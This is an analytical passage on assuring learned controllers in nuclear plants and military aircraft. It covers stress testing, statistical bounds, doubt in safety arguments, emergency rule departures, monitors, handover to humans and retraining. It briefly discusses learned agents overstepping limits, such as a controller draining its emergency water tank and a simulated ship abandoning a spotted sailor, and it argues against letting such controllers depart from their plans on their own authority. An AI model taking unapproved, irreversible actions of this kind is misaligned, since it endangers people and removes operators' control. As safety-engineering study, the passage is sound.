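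Lee and colleagues also developed a version of adaptive stress testing that runs a new system alongside an old one and rewards the adversary for making only the new one fail. Developers could use it to compare a retrained policy with its predecessor. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applies the method to flight management software and shows a predicted turn that runs about three nautical miles past its intended end. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships.

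### What the simulation gap takes away

An adversarial search can find only failures that the simulator can produce. Lee and colleagues assumed that sensors were perfect and that pilots always obeyed an advisory after a fixed delay, so their search could not find a collision caused by a bad altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored the advisory.

More simulated hours do not reveal the effects of anything the simulator omits. A simulator that warms the cooling loop by 2 °C a step will never show what happens when fouling raises that to 3 °C, even if it runs for 3 billion hours. Similarly, in the tests by Singletary and colleagues, the F-16 slightly exceeded its load limit because their model had simplified how the aircraft responds to commands.

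A very long clean record can even be a warning. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show that a small chance of a systematic fault puts a ceiling on what any number of agreeing observations can establish. Suppose a policy is equally likely to be sound or to fail once in 1,000 runs, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the program checking the runs is broken and passes everything. After a very large number of passes, the probability that the policy is sound approaches

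$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 0.99,$$

and no further passes will raise it. Testers can do better by deliberately including a policy that they know is faulty. If the checker passes that one too, they have found the problem.

### Licensing gates for a simulated nuclear plant

Ibrahim and Lim (2025), in *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control*, tried to turn simulator tests into evidence for a nuclear regulator. Their learned agent adjusts a nuclear plant's turbine steam valve so that the plant's output follows grid demand. They trained it for 15 million steps and compared it with two conventional controllers, a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller and a fuzzy-logic controller. An automatic search tuned both conventional controllers, which makes the comparison fairer.

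Each controller faced eight fixed scenarios, including sudden changes in load, noisy sensors and a series of faults. To pass a scenario, it had to clear four "licensing gates":

- no time in an unsafe condition
- a severity score of at most 1.00, which combines frequency error, valve movement and turbine overspeed
- a score of at least 0.90 for following demand
- turbine overspeed of at most 5 per cent

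The learned agent passed every scenario, and the conventional controllers failed some of the severe ones. The agent also moved the valve less.

Ibrahim and Lim chose the gates themselves, so passing them does not mean that a regulator would grant a licence. They also based their conclusions on one run of each scenario. They wanted a test that could show safety "beyond any statistical doubt" and made every run exactly repeatable, but repeatability removes doubt only about the eight scenarios tested. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what a plant might encounter, eight passes would leave an upper limit of 31 per cent on the chance of failing the next one. They report "uniform pass/fail outcomes" from a separate check with three random seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the conventional controllers' failures in the main test.

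The model has more serious problems. In the published equations, the reactor's power does not respond to temperature, and the valve position does not appear in the equations for fuel and coolant temperature. No controller could have overheated the fuel by moving the valve, so part of the first gate tested nothing. The paper also sets the trip limit for low grid frequency at 49 Hz on a 60 Hz grid. At full power, the median lowest frequency was 58.956 Hz with the learned agent and 58.949 Hz with the PID controller, so both medians were almost 10 Hz above the limit.

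The study is a useful template for a test programme because the researchers set the pass marks in advance and kept records of every run, but it offers no evidence about learned control of cooling. Ibrahim and Lim plan to restore the missing temperature effects and connect the simulator to real control hardware, which would make the same pass marks more informative.

### Learned agents in real fighters

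Flight tests replace the simulated aircraft with a real one. The best-known flights of learned agents used the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later carried the safety filter. These flights grew out of a simulated dogfighting contest that DARPA, the US defence research agency, held in 2020. The winning agent beat an expert human pilot. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one of the eight finalists, an agent that switched between policies trained for different parts of a fight.

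In December 2022, DARPA's teams put their agents aboard the X-62A. Lockheed Martin reported in early 2023 that an agent had flown the aircraft for more than 17 hours. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes several sorties against simulated opponents. In September 2023, an agent flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard could take control, but according to DARPA they never needed to during the dogfights.

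Even if all 17 hours were free of failures, the upper limit would be

$$\frac{3}{17} \approx 0.18 \text{ per hour},$$

or about one failure every six hours. And the software kept changing. DARPA counted more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. If a version flies only once, a clean flight supports an upper limit of 95 per cent on its chance of failing the next time.

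These flights support the claim that a policy trained in simulation can fly a real fighter through violent manoeuvres, and that a team can change it quickly. They were not meant to measure a failure rate. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, reports that one team prepared a new type of neural network for live flight within six months. It also lists what the X-62A tests had not included, such as real-world sensors and uncooperative opponents. The safety pilots who protected the aircraft are another reason for caution, because their presence meant that the flights tested the agent and the pilot together.

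Later flights have tested harder conditions but added little statistical confidence. In May and June 2025, Centaur, an agent built by the German company Helsing, controlled a Saab Gripen E on three flights with a safety pilot aboard. It practised combat beyond visual range, and on the third flight its opponent was a real Gripen D. Three flights without a failure leave an upper limit of 63 per cent on the probability of failure per flight. Two American programmes could eventually supply many more flight hours. DARPA's AIR programme will study several agents working with incomplete information, and the Air Force's VENOM project will use F-16s in their operational configuration.

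### Doubt about the argument itself

Since direct testing cannot reach the strictest targets, a safety case has to get there by argument, and the argument may be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, put this into a formula. Suppose an assessor has confidence $p_L$ that the failure probability is no higher than $q_L$, and is sure that it is no higher than $q_H$ even if the argument is wrong. Then the probability of an accident on the next demand is at most

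$$p_L\, q_L + (1 - p_L)\, q_H.$$

With 99 per cent confidence in a claim of $10^{-9}$, and a worst case of $10^{-3}$, this gives

$$0.99 \times 10^{-9} + 0.01 \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-5}.$$

The bound is ten thousand times higher than the claim because almost all of it comes from the 1 per cent of doubt. Tightening the claim to $10^{-12}$ would therefore barely lower the bound.

The argument for the hypothetical cooling-pump controller had five supporting claims. If engineers are 99 per cent sure of each, they can be sure of only about 95 per cent for the whole. (Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, develop a systematic way to do such calculations from the structure of an argument.) Suppose the argument claims a yearly accident probability of $10^{-5}$, and the worst case is $10^{-2}$. The bound is then

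$$0.95 \times 10^{-5} + 0.05 \times 10^{-2} \approx 5 \times 10^{-4},$$

fifty times the claim.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, suggest a remedy. Engineers can prepare a fall-back argument that supports a more modest claim if the main one fails. In the pump example, they might be 95 per cent sure that a separate cooling system would keep the yearly probability to $10^{-4}$ even if the main argument were wrong. The bound falls to

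$$0.95 \times 10^{-5} + 0.05\,(0.95 \times 10^{-4} + 0.05 \times 10^{-2}) \approx 4 \times 10^{-5}.$$

In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) points out that such evidence would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, and that regulators are right to want it anyway.

Safe operation also lowers the bound, but slowly. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor who is 80 per cent sure of a claim of $10^{-5}$ needs 1,000 demands without an accident before they can believe even $10^{-4}$. This is a good reason to introduce a learned controller at one plant, under close watch, before installing it at twenty.

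The method's weak point is that nobody has good figures for how often safety arguments are wrong, or how badly. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to collect this data. The 737 MAX is one case where an accepted claim failed, but a single case does not give a rate. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) applies the same reasoning to physics experiments and assumes for illustration that only one careful safety argument in 10,000 contains a serious error, which would be a remarkably low rate. Even then, a claim of $10^{-9}$ would be the larger part of the bound only if the chance of disaster after such an error were below $10^{-5}$.

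The formula can also give a better bound for a weaker claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a choice between a strong claim held with less confidence and a weaker one held with more. With a worst case of $10^{-2}$, being 90 per cent sure of $10^{-7}$ gives a bound of about $10^{-3}$, while being 99 per cent sure of $10^{-4}$ gives $2 \times 10^{-4}$.

### Sharing the target between layers

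The usual reply to all this is that a learned controller doesn't have to meet the whole target alone. The hypothetical pump controller may cause one shutdown in 20 years, and the protection system behind it may fail on one demand in 10,000. Sixty clean years would support the first figure, which ten plants could supply in six years, although they would have to run the controller before the evidence was complete. For the second, engineers could feed 30,000 simulated emergencies to the real protection equipment. At ten minutes each, that would take about seven months. Multiplying the two figures gives

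$$0.05 \times 10^{-4} = 5 \times 10^{-6} \text{ a year}.$$

Testing that claim directly would take 600,000 clean reactor-years. The saving is enormous, and all of it depends on the multiplication.

Butler and Finelli show how much a reliability estimate can depend on assuming that failures are independent. They consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams. All three run once a second, and if one errs, the other two outvote it. Each version fails on one execution in a million. If the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they are not, its probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

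In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that Butler and Finelli discuss, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and far more of them failed together than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain one reason. Some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose a tenth of all inputs are hard, and two programs each fail on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each fails on 1 per cent of inputs overall, so independence would predict a joint failure on 1 in 10,000. The real figure is

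$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = \frac{1}{1{,}000}.$$

A learned policy and its monitor could easily fail on the same inputs. For example, a fouled heat exchanger takes the policy outside the conditions it was trained on and makes the monitor's predictions wrong at the same time. A protection system that only compares a temperature with a fixed limit is much less likely to fail this way, which is a reason to prefer it to a more sophisticated one.

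The 30,000 simulated emergencies may also differ from the ones a learned controller would cause. Engineers would probably take them from the plant's list of known faults, such as burst pipes and stopped pumps. The controller might cause a different kind of emergency, perhaps by making the pumps repeatedly speed up and slow down until the flow readings become unreliable. If the protection system failed in one in 100 of those emergencies, the yearly figure would be $0.05 \times 10^{-2} = 5 \times 10^{-4}$, a hundred times worse than the result of the earlier multiplication.

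Engineers can test whether the layers fail independently. They could use adaptive stress testing to search for the emergencies that this particular policy is most likely to cause, then replay them through the real protection equipment. A joint failure would show that the layers are not independent, but the absence of one would be weaker evidence that they are. Butler and Finelli describe two software versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. They fail together about a thousand times more often than they would if their failures were independent, yet a joint failure would probably not occur in 100 years of testing.

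## When conditions leave the plan or the controller changes

Test results and safety arguments cover only the conditions engineers anticipated and the version of the controller they examined. An emergency can take an aircraft or cooling system outside those conditions, and retraining replaces that version of the controller.

### Permission to break the rules

American law already allows people to leave the plan in an emergency. Pilots have this permission under section 91.3 of the aviation rules, eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. Section 50.54(x), part of NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, allows nuclear plants to depart from the licence and from the technical specifications, the detailed operating limits attached to it.

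| | Pilot | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | An in-flight emergency requires immediate action | Public health and safety need the action immediately, and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent |
| Extent | As far as the emergency requires | Reasonable action |
| Who decides | The pilot in command | At least a licensed senior operator, before the action |
| Report | A written report if the FAA requests one | Notice to the NRC as soon as practical, and within an hour |

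A pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must also tell the controllers as soon as possible, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015). At a nuclear plant, someone senior to the licensed operator may make the decision without holding an operator's licence, according to the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008). The one-hour deadline comes from the NRC's separate reporting rule, which eCFR also publishes.

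The NRC (1982) proposed the nuclear rule because licence conditions then applied in all circumstances, and strict compliance could prevent a crew from protecting the public. It gave an example from Three Mile Island, where the crew needed to isolate the accumulators to keep nitrogen out of the core. Accumulators are tanks of water under nitrogen pressure that empty into the cooling loop when the loop's pressure falls. The technical specifications prohibited isolating them because nobody had foreseen the need. The NRC added that emergency procedures can conflict when several failures occur at once, and that a routine equipment test can fall due during an emergency.

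The NRC decided not to require its own staff's agreement to each departure, partly because that would shift the burden of safety away from the plant's operator. It would review each one afterwards and penalise only those that were unreasonable in the circumstances.

The 2026 reforms have so far left this power almost unchanged. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* repeats the same conditions for Part 53, the new licensing route. The main difference is that at plants that need no human action in an accident, a "generally licensed reactor operator", a new and simpler kind of licence holder, may approve a departure. In July the NRC proposed a much larger revision, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, but its summary of major provisions does not include emergency departures. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes another proposal,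 from September, that would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff and update the reporting of non-emergency events, the category that includes the one-hour notice. The reforms may therefore change who can approve a departure and how plants report it to the NRC.

### Should a learned controller have this discretion?

These rules give the decision to a person, even when the aircraft has nobody on board. For small drones, eCFR's *In-flight emergency* gives it to the remote pilot. A learned controller could propose a departure but not approve it.

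There are serious reasons to change that. A monitor that protects a tank's emergency reserve will withhold water from an overheating core unless someone wrote the exception in advance. Human approval also requires time and a working connection. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) describes a hypothetical air taxi flight over a city in which a thunderstorm blocks the route, communications deteriorate and another aircraft enters the same corridor. If the link fails completely, nobody on the ground can approve a new route, and following the old one would take the passengers into the storm. The article recommends that regulators define in advance which emergency decisions software may make alone, with a review afterwards.

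The first argument against giving a learned policy this authority comes from an objection that NRC Commissioner Gilinsky attached to the 1982 proposal. He wanted a senior operator to make the decision because he understood that ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the reasons for the technical specifications. A learned policy has the same gap, because its training may have included a penalty for crossing a limit but not the accident analysis that explains why the limit exists. An investigator also cannot question a policy about its judgement or hold it responsible, so the people who gave it the authority would have to be accountable.

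The policy would also use its discretion in exactly the conditions for which engineers have least evidence. Suppose a plant meets an emergency that truly requires a departure once in 1,000 years, and the controller wrongly detects one once in ten years. The share of its departures that are justified is then

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.1} \approx 1 \text{ per cent}.$$

Letting a learned controller depart from the plan on its own authority is acceptable only if a mistaken departure would do little harm. An unnecessary shutdown mostly means lost electricity generation, whereas releasing the emergency water by mistake could leave the core unprotected. It therefore makes sense to let the controller shut the reactor down without approval, but not to let it carry out new actions it has devised itself.

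### What improvising well would require

In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) studied what an agent would need to know to improvise acceptably. They argue that neither training nor better rules can remove every conflict in advance. An agent would have to recognise that a conflict is new, identify its type, look for other relevant information, compare courses of action, and monitor the one it chooses.

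In one simulation by Jones and colleagues, an autonomous ship has an urgent order to return to port. When it is 20 nautical miles from port, it detects that a sailor fell overboard somewhere behind it. The ship can go back about 10 miles and still have enough fuel to reach port. The researchers ran 1,000 cases and gave different weights to rescuing the sailor and returning safely. One setting seemed a good compromise, but it sometimes made the ship turn for home after spotting the sailor.

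Most people would regard that as abandoning someone, because a rescuer who has found a victim has a duty to continue. A policy that never left a sailor it had spotted performed nearly as well on both measures. The average results therefore didn't reveal a decision that people would reject, much as an average safety cost can fail to reveal one long period of overheating.

Ranking the duties does not always help. In another simulation, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the agent has the same duty to all four but can reach only one in time. Going to the ship where intervention was expected to save the most ransom worked better than going to the nearest or most valuable ship. Jones and colleagues then added a message that more merchant ships now carried water cannons and could defend themselves. This information changes which ship most needs help, although it is not part of the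 original duty.

A cooling controller could face a similar problem if two parts of a plant needed the same emergency water. To choose well, it would need to know about repairs in progress, portable pumps on their way and instruments that the crew no longer trusted. Jones and colleagues assume that the agent has the relevant knowledge, and they did not study what people would decide in their scenarios. Their work lists requirements for such an agent, so it does little yet to justify relying on one in a safety case.

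### Retreating to a known state

A fixed fallback needs much less judgement. In *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies*, Cetiner and Ramuhalli (2019) chose a *finite state machine*, a fixed list of operating modes with rules for moving between them, to coordinate a proposed small reactor. They preferred it to methods that search for the best plan because finite state machines have a longer industrial record and are easier to test.

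For the hypothetical pump controller, the modes might be learned control, conventional control, reduced power, and shutdown with cooling. Software could move the plant down this list by itself, but only an operator could move it back up. Engineers can examine every permitted change of mode before the plant runs.

Shutdown is not the end of the retreat, because the core still needs cooling. Even the NRC's rule on accident insurance treats shutdown and long-term removal of decay heat as separate parts of reaching a "safe and stable condition". A day after shutdown, the 10 megawatts that a large reactor still produces can boil away about 16 tonnes of water an hour:

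$$\frac{10 \text{ MJ/s}}{2.26 \text{ MJ/kg}} \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \approx 16{,}000 \text{ kg}.$$

But the heat keeps falling, so a reactor that has working cooling becomes easier to look after with every hour.

An aircraft can circle while someone decides what to do, but circling uses fuel or battery charge and so reduces how far it can fly to land. Suppose a drone has 20 minutes of battery left and flies a kilometre a minute. In still air, it can reach landing sites up to 20 kilometres away, and each minute of hovering reduces that distance by about a kilometre. The retreat ends in a landing, which is one of the harder things an aircraft does, and the nearest suitable site changes throughout the flight. A retreat that was safe at take-off may therefore be impossible half an hour later.

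Retreating too readily also has drawbacks for a reactor. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* lets the agency choose not to enforce a limit when compliance would force an unnecessary shutdown or power change without a safety benefit. Each shutdown also uses the protection and cooling equipment, so a controller that retreats at every unusual reading adds risk.

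### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A controller can fall back in time only if something detects that it has left its training conditions. Jones and colleagues point out that this detection must happen before the agent acts on its existing policy.

The simplest detector compares each reading with the range seen in training, but it misses unusual combinations. Suppose coolant temperature and pump speed usually rose together in training, with a correlation of 0.9. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the number of standard deviations by which each reading differs from its average. A measure called the Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

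$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2(0.9)\,z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1 - 0.9^2}.$$

If coolant temperature and pump speed are both two standard deviations high, $D^2$ is about 4. If the coolant is equally hot but the pump speed is two standard deviations low, $D^2$ is 80. Each reading is within its usual range, but together they suggest that the pump is not responding to its commands.

Engineers must then choose a threshold. If the training readings follow a two-dimensional bell curve, a threshold of 27.6 gives a false alarm on one check in a million. At one check every ten seconds, that is about three false alarms a year. A plant whose controller may cause only one shutdown in 20 years could not shut down at each alarm, but it could switch to conventional control.

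Another method is to train several policies from different random starting weights and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This works less well when the policies make the same mistake. For example, policies trained in the submarine simulator could all recommend full heating when one leg is much hotter than the other.

Readings can also look familiar when the machine itself has changed, such as when a cooling loop's heat exchanger becomes fouled. The monitor in the earlier example needed five steps to detect the fouling, but the loop could overheat in three. Even with a monitor, the system therefore needs a safety margin large enough to cover the time detection takes.

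### Handing over to a person

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected because its speed readings were unreliable, and the pilots had to fly by hand at night. Valid readings returned within about a minute, but by then a pilot had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

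The autopilot had detected a real problem and transferred control to qualified people, but they did not understand the situation in time. Remote pilots could have even less time. Two aircraft flying toward each other at 100 knots each close about 1.5 kilometres in the 15 seconds a remote pilot might need to understand what is happening. The World Economic Forum's article warns that a person can be formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to control the outcome.

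It is better to stabilise the machine before transferring control to a person. On flight 447, holding the existing pitch and engine thrust would probably have kept the aircraft flying safely while the crew worked out what had failed. A cooling system could run its pumps at full speed under conventional control, display the reason, and change nothing else until the operator confirms. If the machine cannot stay safe for as long as a person needs to take over, the safety case should not count that person as a protection.

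### What retraining changes

Engineers may retrain a policy because the plant has changed or because operation has revealed a fault. Correcting one response changes weights that other responses also use, so a small repair can alter those responses too.

The invented pump policy with two neurons shows how evidence can be lost. Its original formula was $u = 80 + 5h_1 - 5h_2$, where $u$ is the pump speed in per cent. Suppose retraining produces

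$$u = 80 + 4.8h_1 - 4.9h_2.$$

Between 299 and 304 °C, the new speed stays within 0.6 percentage points of the old one. It also never falls below 80 per cent, so engineers could again prove that it stays above the required 75 per cent.

But the loop needs the pump at 90 per cent to hold its temperature steady. The old policy ran it at exactly that speed from 302 °C upwards. With $x$ as the number of degrees above 300 °C, the new policy gives $89.8 - 0.1x$ in that range, so the coolant keeps warming and the pump gradually slows. Coolant at 304 °C would stay there indefinitely under the old policy, but under the new one it passes the loop's limit of 320 °C on the 66th step. The proof that the coolant stays in a safe range therefore no longer holds after retraining, although the proof about single commands still does.

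Much of the evidence around a policy can remain valid when the policy changes. In the argument for the hypothetical pump controller, only the claim about how often the policy causes a shutdown would need new evidence. This is a practical reason to make the safety argument depend as little as possible on what the policy has learned.

### The nuclear test for changes

Section 50.59 of the NRC's rules lets a licensee change a plant without prior approval if the change requires no new technical specification and passes eight tests. If it fails any test, the licensee needs a licence amendment. The table applies the tests to a retrained pump controller and combines the two about consequences.

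| The licensee needs approval if the change would | Retrained pump controller |
|---|---|
| Make an analysed accident more than minimally more frequent | Unknown until engineers have new evidence about the policy's shutdown rate |
| Make important safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction | Possible if the policy wears shared equipment faster |
| More than minimally worsen the consequences of an analysed accident or malfunction | No, if the thermal analysis covers every speed sequence the limiter allows |
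| Make a new type of accident possible | Unlikely while the policy commands only these pumps |
| Make a malfunction with a new result possible | Yes, if the safety report considered a stuck speed but not repeated speeding up and slowing down |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier such as the fuel cladding | No, if the thermal analysis still applies |
| Depart from an evaluation method in the safety report | Possible if engineers replace a simulator described there |

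The rule does not define "minimal" as a number. Suppose a licensee interprets it as 10 per cent and wants to measure the shutdown rate that precisely. The relative uncertainty after $N$ shutdowns is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so for 95 per cent confidence

$$\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{N}} = 0.1, \quad \text{so} \quad N \approx 270.$$

At one shutdown every 20 years, that takes 5,400 years of operation. A thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than the plant, could simulate that much operation in two days, though the results would be subject to the simulation gap.

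Under the NRC's July proposal, licensees could use calculated risk to show that an increase in accident frequency or malfunctions is minimal. They could also change some evaluation methods without prior approval if they had an acceptable programme for checking their models and measuring uncertainty. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the risk results would supplement the existing safety analysis, not replace it. The NRC's chairman hoped a final rule would reach the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

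This could make it easier to approve a better simulator for testing retrained policies, but the policy itself would still lack a failure probability. A licensee would do better to show that the plant tolerates any command the limiter allows.

### Modified flight software

American aviation rules classify a design change as minor only if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, including reliability and the way the aircraft operates. All other changes are major and need fuller approval. When developers modify flight software, they analyse which requirements, code and tests the change affects, then repeat the affected work.

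If a cooling team used the same method, changing the limiter's minimum speed would affect one requirement and a few tests. Retraining the policy would affect every requirement that depends on its behaviour, even though the program that runs the network stayed the same. The team could keep the limiter's test results but would have to repeat all the policy tests.

DO-178C allows developers to verify a file of settings separately from the program that reads it, which might offer a shortcut for verifying a file of weights. One condition is that they can verify all the program behaviour that results from the file's contents. Nobody can do this for a large network by testing. A verifier might come close for a small policy with a complete list of required properties, but it would be hard to show that the list is complete.

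The two approaches complement each other because engineers can use the aviation analysis to identify which evidence they must replace and the nuclear test to determine whether they can approve the change themselves.

### Releasing a new version in stages

The safest way to improve a policy is to keep the version in service frozen and train its successor separately. For the pump controller, a staged release might work like this:

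1. Engineers repeat the proofs and simulator tests, including every failure that earlier versions produced.
2. The new policy runs beside the old one at a plant, but its commands do not reach the pumps.
3. It controls the pumps at one plant within a narrower range than the limiter normally allows.
4. Engineers widen the range, then install the policy at other plants.

Running the new policy beside the old one, like shadow flying, does not show the effects of the new policy's commands. The third stage does, but slowly. If the new policy would cause one shutdown a year on average, a one-year trial has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none, and a three-year trial has a 5 per cent chance. Installing the policy at ten plants at once would reveal the fault sooner, but would expose all ten to it.

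Engineers should keep the old version of a retrained policy ready in case the new one performs badly. But if they retrained the policy because the plant had a new heat exchanger, the old version may no longer be suitable either. A conventional controller tested with the new equipment would be a better fallback.

### Updating the safety case

Even when a learned controller's policy is frozen, the plant keeps changing as pumps wear and sensors drift. The safety case therefore needs to list the measurements that would show that its assumptions no longer hold.

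Suppose engineers expect the pump controller to cause one shutdown in 20 years and give that expectation the same weight as 20 years of operating experience. After $k$ shutdowns in $t$ years, a simple Bayesian estimate of the yearly rate is

$$\frac{1 + k}{20 + t}.$$

Two shutdowns in the first two years would raise the estimate to 3/22 a year, or about one every seven years. Other faults cause a shutdown every 20 years, so the protection system would face almost 0.19 demands a year, nearly twice the 0.1 that the plant can tolerate. The operator should then return to conventional control until someone finds the cause. Ten years without a shutdown would lower the estimate only to one every 30 years. After retraining, the count should start again.

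Besides counting shutdowns, the operator has to measure the protections themselves, such as the water in reserve and the condition of standby pumps. A shutdown count would not have revealed the controller that drained its emergency tank. The operator also has to check whether the monitor's model still matches the plant.

The 320 °C loop shows how such a measurement could be used before anything fails. Its monitor allows reduced pumping up to a reading of 311 °C, on the assumption that the coolant warms by 2 °C a step. If the logs show that deposits have raised the rate to 2.5 °C, the same calculation gives

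$$320 - (4 \times 2.5) - 1 = 309\ \text{°C}.$$

The operator can lower the monitor's limit to 309 °C and schedule a cleaning, without retraining the policy.
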